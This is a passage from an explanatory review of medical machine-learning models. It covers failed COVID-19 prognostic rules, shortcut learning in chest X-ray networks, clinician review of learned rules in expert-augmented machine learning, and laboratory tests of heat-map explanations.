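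Yan and colleagues had trained the final tree on a random 70% of their training patients. Other researchers took the published data and code and repeated this step 1,000 times, with a different random 70% each time. They tested every tree on the same 110 patients, 13 of whom had died. The results for survivors hardly varied, but depending on which patients were chosen for training, a tree correctly predicted anywhere from 8 of the 13 deaths (62%) to all 13, with an average of 86%. Of the patients a tree predicted would die, between 52% and 81% did, with an average of 70%.

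The claim of ten days' warning was also weak. Even one day before the outcome, some of the trees predicted only two-thirds of the deaths. The original test had also used each patient's last complete blood sample. For patients who died, staff may have taken that sample shortly before death.

The training and test patients also differed greatly. In the training data 45% had died, compared with 12% in the test group and far fewer among infected people generally. A tree trained on data where almost half the patients died will tend to predict death too often elsewhere. On the average figures above, the trees wrongly predicted death for roughly 5% of survivors. If they kept the same error rates in a hospital where 3% of patients die, only about 35% of their predictions of death would be correct. Yan and colleagues wanted doctors to use the rule to decide whom to treat first, so most of the patients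 given priority there would have been survivors wrongly predicted to die.

*Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, a study of a different blood marker, reports that the rule failed when tested on a new group of Dutch patients. The same study built a new model from the three markers plus age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and 0.88 in early samples from a second group, but 0.60 in a third. The confidence interval for the third group ran from 0.45 to 0.75, so the model may have been no better than guessing there.

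Many prognostic scores from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic were disappointing. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) tested 22 models, 17 of them designed for COVID-19, on 411 patients at a London hospital. None was consistently more useful than age alone for predicting death, or oxygen saturation alone for predicting deterioration. Age alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.76.

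The trouble was more likely in the exact thresholds and how the tree combined them, which fitted a few hundred patients from one region at one stage of the epidemic. Nothing in these results suggests that LDH is irrelevant to COVID-19. A doctor who reads such a rule can judge whether high LDH is a bad sign, but she needs data from more patients to tell whether the threshold is in the right place.

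### Marks on images

Shortcuts similar to the earlier example, the word PORTABLE on a chest film, also occur in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two institutions combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

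The network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both lower than its AUC on the combined patients. The combined AUC could be higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. If we pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first probably comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so a network can rank most pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by sorting the X-rays by hospital, without using the images.

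A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right about more than 99.9% of the images from both institutions. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may affect the whole picture in ways no radiologist would notice.

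To check that the network was exploiting the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each institution. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients overall in every set, and only its distribution between the two institutions changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
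| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on those from Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, which could have had other causes, such as Mount Sinai's labels counting pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on X-rays from a single institution also lost little accuracy in Indiana, and those small losses could have been due to chance.

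Even at Mount Sinai, the combined network's AUC would have fallen from 0.931 to about 0.8, because all the patients would have come from one hospital and recognising it would not have helped identify those with pneumonia. Training on one hospital's images doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two sources apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the source of an image to help predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in scanners only after looking through the images.

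A network can learn to detect signs of medical care instead of disease. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Many images labelled as pneumothorax in public collections show patients who already have a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to find the drain, and would then miss a pneumothorax in an emergency patient who doesn't have a drain yet. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) cites research that found lower accuracy in untreated patients, and other work in which ECG cables served as a sign of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Similarly, dermatologists often draw round a suspicious mole with surgical ink before photographing it, and a network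 can learn to associate the ink with melanoma.

Testing at another hospital may not expose these shortcuts, because hospitals everywhere put drains in patients with a pneumothorax. A more revealing test would use only patients without a drain. Models that also read text may need another precaution, because a request to check a drain's position on the X-ray form reveals the diagnosis even when somebody has removed the drain from the image.

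Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients, so several teams took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the collections, however trivial, predicts the label perfectly.

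DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and their negatives from 112,120 X-rays taken at the NIH before the pandemic. The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost just as much. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it was not explained by Spanish patients who had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs.

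Heat maps then helped to locate the shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left or right marker, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. To test whether these regions mattered, DeGrave and colleagues changed the images and ran the networks again. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect in 1,000 trials. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the frame multiplied the odds by about 700, apparently because patients in the positive collection tended to sit higher in their images.

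DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the markers and the borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The collections therefore contained real signs of the disease, and the classifiers may have used them alongside the shortcuts.

Using a more uniform source of images didn't help. DeGrave and colleagues trained new networks on positive and negative X-rays that all came from the Valencia region, and these also did well on images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere. The negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, and that difference was apparently enough to cause the same problem.

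Good results at other hospitals would not have shown that the networks relied on real signs of COVID-19 either. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays equally well at a new hospital and at its own. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That seems plausible, but they inferred it from the size of the drop in performance and the shortcuts that carry over, rather than measuring it directly.

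A shortcut of this kind can reflect a true association and still mislead a doctor. DeGrave gives the example of a system that reports COVID-19 partly because the patient looks old on the X-ray. The doctor already knows her patient's age, so if she assumes the result reflects something in the lungs, she will count age twice.

### How common the fault is

We know about all these cases because someone looked for a fault and found one. A search that finds nothing is harder to publish, and a company that discovers a shortcut in an unreleased product can fix it without telling anyone. The published cases show that the fault occurs in several kinds of data, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many models researchers examined without finding anything.

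Studies that examine a fixed set of models or datasets are more informative, though they are still small. In the study by Zech and colleagues, networks performed significantly worse at hospitals other than those where they were trained in three of five comparisons. But performance can drop for reasons other than a shortcut, for example because the new patients are harder to diagnose, and testing at another hospital won't reveal a shortcut that works equally well there.

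*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for shortcuts in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in the collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three assembled by medical professionals. This suggests that careful collection helps, though those three could still contain shortcuts in features that were not tested. One of them came from BIMCV, which also supplied the positive Valencian images that DeGrave and colleagues paired with negatives from a different collection. Their networks still failed on images from other sources. Whether a set of images contains a shortcut can therefore depend on what developers combine it with.

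Estimating how many diagnostic models rely on shortcuts would require a random sample of models in use, along with their training data and a record of how each image was made. Boland and colleagues consider it impractical to track every possible shortcut, because hospitals record such details inconsistently. Their method doesn't require each shortcut to be labelled. They train a "teacher" network on a small, carefully chosen set of images, then train a larger "student" network on all the data while pushing its internal layers to match the teacher's. In many of their experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data. But they had inserted shortcuts themselves, so they knew which images were clean. A developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut could easily choose a small set that contains it.

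No one knows how many patients such faults have harmed, either. The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks before any trial. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 classifiers was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors had a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

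## Studies in which clinicians check learned rules

The pneumonia researchers learned the reason for the asthma rule by asking doctors about it at a meeting. Expert-augmented machine learning makes this kind of consultation systematic. Clinicians rate every rule in a model without seeing what the records show, and researchers then investigate the rules for which the ratings differ most from the records. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, using 24,508 intensive care cases from a Boston hospital. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital.

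### How the method works

The procedure starts with boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Every path from the top of a tree to one of its ends becomes a rule. For example, a path might require an age over 75, a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10. The rule has the value 1 for a patient who meets all three conditions and 0 for anyone else.

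In this study the trees yielded about 2,000 rules, far too many to review, so a sparse regression was used to reduce the number. Like logistic regression, it gives each rule a weight, but it also penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This left 126 rules with nonzero weights. On patients held back for testing, these readable rules had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among patients who died and the accuracy among those who survived.

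Fifteen clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, then rated the rules on a website. For each rule, the site showed typical values and ranges for the patients who met it, beside the same figures for all patients. It did not show how many of those who met the rule had died. The clinicians chose one of five answers, from a large decrease in the risk of death to a large increase. Rating all 126 rules took them 41 minutes on average.

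The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk in two ways, by the death rate in each subgroup and by the clinicians' average rating, and subtracted one rank from the other:

ΔRank = rank by observed risk − rank by clinicians' ratings

A large negative value means that the clinicians thought a subgroup was in more danger than the records show. (One passage of the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but its results fit this version.)

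Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether staff will take a child off the ventilator 12 hours later without having to put the breathing tube back within two days. The regression kept 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them. Digitale and colleagues also divided each difference by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers, so a disagreement with the records counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another.

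One of their rules covered children 12 hours into ventilation who were slightly less sedated than average and whom staff had not recorded as ineligible for a breathing trial. In the training data, none of these cases ended in success 12 hours later, so the rule got rank 1, the lowest chance of success. The clinicians' ratings put it at rank 43. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.65, which gives

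(1 − 43) ÷ 0.65 = −42 ÷ 0.65 ≈ −65

This was by far the most extreme value in the study. The ranks run from the lowest to the highest chance of success, so the negative sign means the clinicians expected a better chance of success than the records showed.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a large difference. For one rule, the two ranks were only 6 places apart, but the clinicians' answers were so similar (a standard deviation of 0.33) that the result was −18. For another, the ranks were 22 places apart, but the clinicians disagreed more (1.06), so the result was only slightly larger in magnitude, at −21. When clinicians are indifferent to a rule, their similar answers can also be mistaken for shared knowledge. The third-largest value in the study came from a rule that most clinicians thought made no difference either way.

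In the last step, the researchers either delete the most disputed rules or refit the model with a penalty on them. One version of the refitting minimises

prediction error + *λ* × Σ (|ΔRankₖ| ÷ SDₖ) × |*c*ₖ|

where *c*ₖ is the weight of rule *k*, SDₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers about it, and *λ* sets how far to trust the clinicians over the data. If *λ* is zero, their ratings have no effect. If it is very large, only the rules on which the two rankings match exactly will keep a weight.

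### Two faults in a well-known database

The clinicians' ratings mostly matched the records. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into five groups by these ratings, the death rate rose from each group to the next. The researchers then looked into the rules for which the ratings and the records disagreed.

One exception was a rule that used the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how responsive a patient is from 3 to 15. The rule covered patients with very low scores but good oxygen and kidney values. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the records. This was reasonable, because a very low score normally means that a patient is gravely ill. But staff cannot assess the responsiveness of a patient who has a breathing tube, and the database gave all such patients the lowest possible score.

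The original data did not record which patients had a tube, so Gennatas and colleagues recovered this from a later release of the database. Among 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died. Among 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died. The death rate across both groups is about 20%, because most patients had tubes. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart will underestimate the risk of death for patients who really are in a coma by about eight percentage points.

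The other fault involved the oxygen ratio, which is the pressure of oxygen in the arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated patients with high ratios as fairly safe, but the records showed more deaths than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and every gap in the training data was filled with the average, 332.6. The two disputed rules had thresholds just above that number, at about 337 and 342.

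A rule that requires a ratio above 337 excludes every patient with a filled-in value, so it selects only patients whose ratio had been measured. About 60% of those had a breathing tube. Above that threshold, 13% of the patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The clinicians were right about what a high ratio means for the lungs, but in this rule it was also an indirect sign that a patient was on a ventilator.

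A list of important variables would not have exposed this fault. The oxygen ratio was the most important variable in a random forest trained on the records, and also the best predictor of the clinicians' ratings. Anyone who compared the two lists would have concluded that the model assessed risk as doctors do. The fault became visible only when the clinicians said whether the ratio should raise or lower the risk, and by how much compared with other rules.

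The ratings did not explain the fault, either. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who were doing related work, with pointing out that the missing ratios were not random. They also note that papers using the database, MIMIC, had largely ignored the miscoded coma scores, although the database had been cited more than ten thousand times by the end of 2018.

### When the clinicians were wrong

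Gennatas and colleagues examined the twelve most disputed rules, six in each direction. Their explanations divide the rules as follows:

| Number of rules | What the clinicians did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overestimated the risk of old age | Clinicians' error |
| 4 | Underestimated the risk of high blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin | Clinicians' error |
| 1 | Overestimated the risk of a very low coma score | Miscoded scores |
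| 2 | Underestimated the risk of a high oxygen ratio | Missing values and breathing tubes |
| 3 | Overestimated the risk of a reduced coma score with a slower heart rate | No cause identified |

On this account, the clinicians were at fault for six of the twelve rules and the data for three. The miscoded scores may also explain the other three rules, since those cover patients with low scores too, but even then the clinicians and the data would be at fault for six rules each.

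There is fairly good evidence that the clinicians misjudged blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail, and bilirubin, which rises when the liver fails. Other studies had already linked both to death. The clinicians knew these tests, but seem to have given them too little weight when the patient was awake and responsive.

Old age is less clear. The two rules covered patients with a median age of about 81 who were alert and had good oxygen ratios. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not by itself raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's physiology is otherwise sound. That may usefully correct doctors' habits. But if doctors tend to admit only the more robust 80-year-olds to intensive care, the records will make age look safer than it is, much as intensive care made asthma look safe. The clinicians' ratings would then be right for 80-year-olds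 in general, though wrong for the patients in the database.

### Performance on other patients

Gennatas and colleagues tested whether removing disputed rules improves a model. Removing them made predictions slightly worse for held-out patients from the original database, as expected, because the regression had chosen the rules that best fitted that database's records, including their faults. They then tested the model on two other datasets. One contained the same patients after the database's managers had rebuilt many of the values from the raw data. The other contained new patients, treated between 2008 and 2012. Removing the rules with the largest disagreements improved performance on both.

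Removing some rules had helped, but performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which the clinicians and the records agreed most closely. Limiting a model to what its reviewers already believe removes true information as well as false information.

The clinicians' ratings also helped the models learn from less data. Models using only the rules with better agreement reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models using all the rules needed about 800. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested on the later release of the database, so it seems to depend on a difference between the training patients and the patients the models were tested on. But all the patients came from a single hospital, and part of the difference came from changes in how the database stored its values.

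Digitale and colleagues had a second children's unit to test on, although it belonged to the same academic medical centre. Their results were:

| Disputed rules removed | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| 1 | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 | 0.808 | 0.796 |

As in the earlier study, performance fell slightly in the original unit and rose slightly in the other unit. The best version gained 0.007 there (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013), which means it would correctly order about seven more of every 1,000 pairs with one success and one failure. Digitale and colleagues say a difference this small is unlikely to matter to patients. They found no serious fault in their data, so there may have been little to correct.

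Deciding how many rules to remove is also difficult in practice. Developers who use patients from their own hospital to decide will usually remove none, because those patients' records have the same faults as the training data. They need a second hospital's records to choose the number and a third's to test the result. Digitale and colleagues did not have a third, so they reported several versions instead of choosing one. The 0.007 is therefore slightly optimistic, because it comes from the version that happened to do best on the test.

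Another limitation of the study is that the model mostly learned when staff chose to take a child off the ventilator, rather than when the child could first have managed without it. The clinicians who rated the rules worked in the same two units, so when their ratings matched the records, they may simply have been recognising their own practice.

### Clinicians who rewrite the rules

The clinicians in both of these studies only gave ratings, but Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians change the rules in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. Their system reads heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen every second and warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. They trained a random forest on 1,702 patients in Guangzhou and extracted 3,198 rules from it. A sparse regression cut these to 389,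 and clinicians reviewed those and kept 180.

Three clinicians scored each of the 389 rules for plausibility from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues removed a rule if it had the lowest possible score and was among the least accurate third. This criterion can account for at most 130 of the 209 rules removed. They give one other reason for removing a rule, that it had the same vital sign both rising and falling, but do not report how many rules they removed for each reason. Under the first criterion, the clinicians could not veto an accurate rule they found implausible, which protects discoveries but would also have protected the oxygen-ratio rules.

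A panel of 15 clinicians then studied the training patients for whom each remaining rule had raised an alarm, including their vital signs over the previous three hours. They changed the rules' conditions or added new ones, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Unlike the San Francisco clinicians, they could see the data. Seeing the data helps a clinician repair a rule, but it also makes it easier to justify a strange pattern.

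Wang and colleagues tested the finished rules on 4,177 patients from MIMIC, who had 2,529 dangerous episodes:

| Model | F1 score | Episodes predicted | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 reviewed rules | 0.53 | 1,045 | 20 minutes |
| Random forest, standard threshold | 0.46 | 851 | 30 minutes |
| Random forest, threshold chosen to maximise F1 | 0.48 | 1,109 | 40 minutes |

The reviewed rules had the best balance between missed episodes and false alarms. More than 70% of their alarms were correct, and they raised only about one alarm per patient every 20 hours. But they missed more than half of the episodes and gave less warning than the random forest. Wang and colleagues suggest the clinicians' rules were conservative. Perhaps clinicians find a rule most convincing when it describes a patient who is already visibly deteriorating.

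It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, because a computer search readjusted the thresholds in the rules after they had finished, and this alone could have raised the score. On patients from the Guangzhou hospital, the F1 score rose from 0.48 for the random forest to 0.52 for the 389 rules, before any clinician had seen them, and then to 0.56 for the final 180. So half of the gain there came from the sparse regression, and the other half came from the clinicians' changes, the threshold search, or both.

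The final rules are also hard to read because each has about nine conditions, many of them on statistical measures of trend that no bedside monitor displays. The system therefore translates them into nine short descriptions, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure. A nurse can check such a description in seconds, but it leaves out the thresholds that triggered the alarm.

Another team asked clinicians to judge rules that predicted badly. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024) tried to predict unplanned visits and hospital admissions from symptom diaries that 214 patients had kept on a smartphone app. There were only 54 such events. The team first asked an expert to write down the conditions that should trigger an alarm. He listed combinations such as fever with fatigue, joint pain and cough, but his rules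 detected none of the events.

An algorithm did somewhat better. The researchers trained it on 85% of the diary entries and tested it on the rest. Its rules caught 6 of 32 critical entries and raised 122 false alarms, so about 5% of the alarms were correct. The researchers set a penalty of 10 for each missed critical entry and 1 for each false alarm. The rules' total penalty was 382, compared with 320 for never raising an alarm.

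Two oncologists then reviewed seven rules that the same algorithm had learned from all the data. They found six reasonable and useful, and proposed sensible changes, such as a blood test for infection before acting on a mild fever, or an extra symptom in a rule that was too general. The researchers tried one such change. The rule's alarms were then correct more often, but it caught fewer events. The oncologists considered the rules a good starting point, and they may well be right. But rules of this kind had been wrong roughly 19 times out of 20, so an expert finding a rule plausible is little evidence that it is accurate.

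Clinicians can also edit additive models like the one that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, in which a curve shows how each variable affects the predicted risk. GAM Changer, a visual editor from researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, lets the user select part of a curve and raise, lower or smooth it. The tool shows how the edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects. Physicians have used it to examine and correct models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. However, its developers' user study involved seven data scientists and evaluated whether the tool was easy to use and suited their work. It did not test whether edited models are safer.

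### Telling a false rule from a discovery

A disagreement between clinicians and data could mean that the data are faulty, that the clinicians are mistaken, or that both are right about different patients. The size of the disagreement does not help to distinguish these cases. In the Boston data, the miscoded coma score produced a difference of −43, and the two rules about old age produced −48 and −44.

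Gennatas and colleagues settled the coma question by finding out how the scores had got into the database and then splitting the subgroup by the factor they suspected, whether a patient had a breathing tube. After the split, the death rates made medical sense. The same approach might settle the question about age. If researchers could compare 80-year-olds in intensive care with others of similar frailty whom doctors did not admit, they could see whether selection explains the low death rate. Without that comparison, the rule could be a discovery or an artefact.

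Testing a rule on other patients can also help. In the study of children on ventilators, the most disputed rule identified a subgroup with no successes in the training data. The success rate in the same subgroup was 20% among later patients in that unit and 40% in the other unit, so the clinicians were right to doubt that these children had no chance. But Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians also misread the rule. They may have thought "12 hours" meant that a child was ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours, when it meant that the child had been on it for 12 hours so far. If so, their rating was partly right by luck.

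A rule that is accurate elsewhere may still mislead, as the asthma rule would wherever hospitals treat patients with asthma quickly. To find out whether the pattern would still hold if treatment changed, researchers need medical knowledge of how it arises or, where ethical, an experiment.

The method also doesn't draw attention to rules on which the clinicians and the data agree. The COVID-19 tree would probably have passed, because a clinician who rates a subgroup as somewhat riskier than average isn't judging whether the threshold for lactic dehydrogenase should be 300 or 365.

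These studies partly support London's worry that clinicians would mistake familiar associations for causes. The clinicians found two faults that accuracy tests on the same records would have missed, but they also rejected rules about kidney and liver function that were probably true. Their ratings are therefore useful for deciding which rules to investigate, but deleting rules based on the ratings alone is risky.

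### Rules that no clinician has checked

Having clinicians review rules takes time and money, and some researchers look for substitutes. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, check models against "critical symptoms", combinations of findings that are enough for a doctor to make a diagnosis. They use abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts about a patient that guarantee the model's output, whatever the other facts are. Suppose a model reports heart disease in everyone who has both chest pain on exertion and high cholesterol, regardless of age or sex, but neither finding is enough alone. For a patient with both, those two findings are an abductive explanation. SHAP would give each finding a score, but would not guarantee that another patient with both findings gets the same result.

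One patient can have several abductive explanations. Sonna and Grastien count a model as aligned on a patient only if every explanation contains all the critical symptoms. Their algorithm tests this by looking for an explanation that omits at least one of these symptoms. On a dataset of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, the best of three models failed the test for fewer than 6% of the critical cases and the worst for about 14%.

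Clinical knowledge guided the cut-off values for the heart data, but no clinician chose the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien searched the training data for a combination that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis. For heart disease, the combination was being female, having typical angina and having no major vessels coloured on fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray. This is an odd sign of disease, because patients in the Cleveland data with no coloured vessels were less likely to have heart disease.

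The heart disease labels may be reversed. In the original data, described on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page, 0 means no disease and 1 to 4 mean disease. People who have worked with a copy on the data-science site Kaggle report that its labels are reversed. The original has 164 patients without disease and 139 with it, whereas Sonna and Grastien count 165 positive cases. Their breast cancer labels may also be reversed, because they count 357 positive diagnoses in a dataset with 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. If the labels are reversed, the study tested whether models rely on signs of good health.

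Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, also used the Cleveland patients, and one of their rules seems to be backwards too. It predicts heart disease when a patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and the ST depression on the ECG is at most 1.4. Reaching a high heart rate during exercise with little ST depression is normally reassuring. The researchers describe no review by clinicians. They argue that their method finds real clinical signals because it selects variables that cardiologists recognise, such as heart rate and ST depression. But a rule can use relevant variables and still get the direction of their effect wrong, and a cardiologist who read this one would probably have noticed.

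The rule also differs from the one that performed best. A neural network first summarised each patient as a list of numbers, and rules based on those numbers had an average AUC of 0.985 for heart disease. Nobody can read such rules, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to imitate each rule using ordinary measurements. The readable versions had an average AUC of 0.717.

Language models can write rules directly. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a statistical summary of the training data. They also prompt it for information about each variable, including the direction of its effect, the medical reason and a suggested threshold. The model uses the summary and its own answers to write a short program of if-then rules or a points score. It then revises the code using a sample of the patients the program got wrong, along with some the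 program had got right before the latest change. After several rounds, the version that does best on separate validation data becomes the final program, which runs without the language model.

This approach did best when data were scarce. With only ten training patients, the programs had an F1 score of 0.623 on one dataset and 0.685 on another, against 0.411 and 0.520 for the rule-list algorithm CORELS. Those scores need a reference point. Half of the test patients had the condition, so a program that calls everyone ill would score

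2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

because half of its positive results are correct and it misses nobody. In a comparison of seven language model configurations, the highest score on the first dataset was 0.664, slightly below that. The program behind it found 90% of the patients with the condition but also flagged 81% of those without it. Results on the second dataset were better, with a top score of 0.731.

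Xu and colleagues don't include a step in which a clinician reads the rules. They keep every version of the program, so a hospital could ask someone to review the final rules and trace how each one changed. They also expect testing on data to expose clinically unreasonable rules, because such rules should cause many errors.

The miscoded coma scores show why that can fail. A language model would probably start with the correct rule that a very low coma score means a high risk of death. This rule would make many errors on the Boston records, because most of the patients with the lowest scores had a breathing tube and survived. Given a sample of those survivors, the model might well weaken the rule. The weaker rule would fit the records better but be more dangerous for a patient who really was in a coma. The San Francisco clinicians exposed the fault because they gave their ratings without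 seeing the records, whereas this model has to revise its medical knowledge until it fits the records.

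## Laboratory tests of explanations for medical images

Clinicians cannot check a heat map the way the San Francisco clinicians could check the 126 rules, by reading and rating each one. Researchers instead test it in a laboratory by changing the image or the network and seeing how the map and the diagnosis change. They use several measures, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

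The most common measure needs a radiologist to draw a line round the diseased area. The researcher keeps only the brightest part of the heat map and divides the number of pixels in both areas by the number in either, a score known as intersection over union. Suppose a heat map marks 400 pixels, the outline covers 500, and they share 200. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, so the overlap is

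200 ÷ 700 = 0.29

Some papers report the Dice coefficient instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For the same map it is 400 ÷ 900, or 0.44, so figures from different papers are easy to misread. The hit rate is more lenient and depends only on whether the single brightest pixel falls inside the outline.

High overlap shows that a map is plausible but not that it is faithful, because the score compares the map with the radiologist's outlines and not with the network's reasoning. If a network relies on the word PORTABLE in an image, a faithful map would highlight the word and score zero, while a method that tends to brighten large structures in the middle of any picture would highlight the lungs, score well and hide the fault.

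Low overlap is also ambiguous, because the network may have used the wrong part of the image, or it may have used the right part and the map may have highlighted a different one.

### Changing the image or the network

To test faithfulness, researchers remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and run the network again. If the network's estimated probability of cancer starts at 0.90 and averages 0.30 as they remove more pixels, the average drop is 0.60. A large drop suggests that the network relied on those pixels. It doesn't show that the pixels are medically relevant, since removing the word PORTABLE would also produce a large drop.

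In the removal test, the output may change because a film with a grey hole in it is unlike the training images, not because the missing part mattered. The test can also fail a faithful map if the evidence is repeated across the image. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so hiding any one of them would have changed the output little.

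In the weight-scrambling test, researchers replace the numbers that the network learned with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output backwards. Full scrambling removes everything the network learned about disease. If the heat map still looks the same, it must come mostly from the picture itself, for instance from the edges of the ribs. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because a map that changes depends on what the network learned but may still misrepresent it.

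In a stability test, researchers make a small change that should not matter, such as brightening the image slightly, and compare the maps before and after. In a stricter version, they retrain the network from a different random start. They often measure how similar the maps are with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method can be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it marks the centre of every image. Different maps from two retrained networks might also both be right, since the networks may have learned to use different parts of the image.

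Researchers can also apply two explanation methods to the same network and image. If the resulting maps disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, though researchers can't tell which from the comparison alone. Maps that agree may still share a flaw.

### The chest X-ray benchmarks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran most of these tests on eight heat-map methods. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and one with boxes drawn round pneumonia. To score overlap, they calculated precision and recall at every possible brightness cut-off. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline (200 of 400 in the example above), and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights (200 of 500). The score is the area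 under the curve of precision against recall, which is 1 for a perfect map.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

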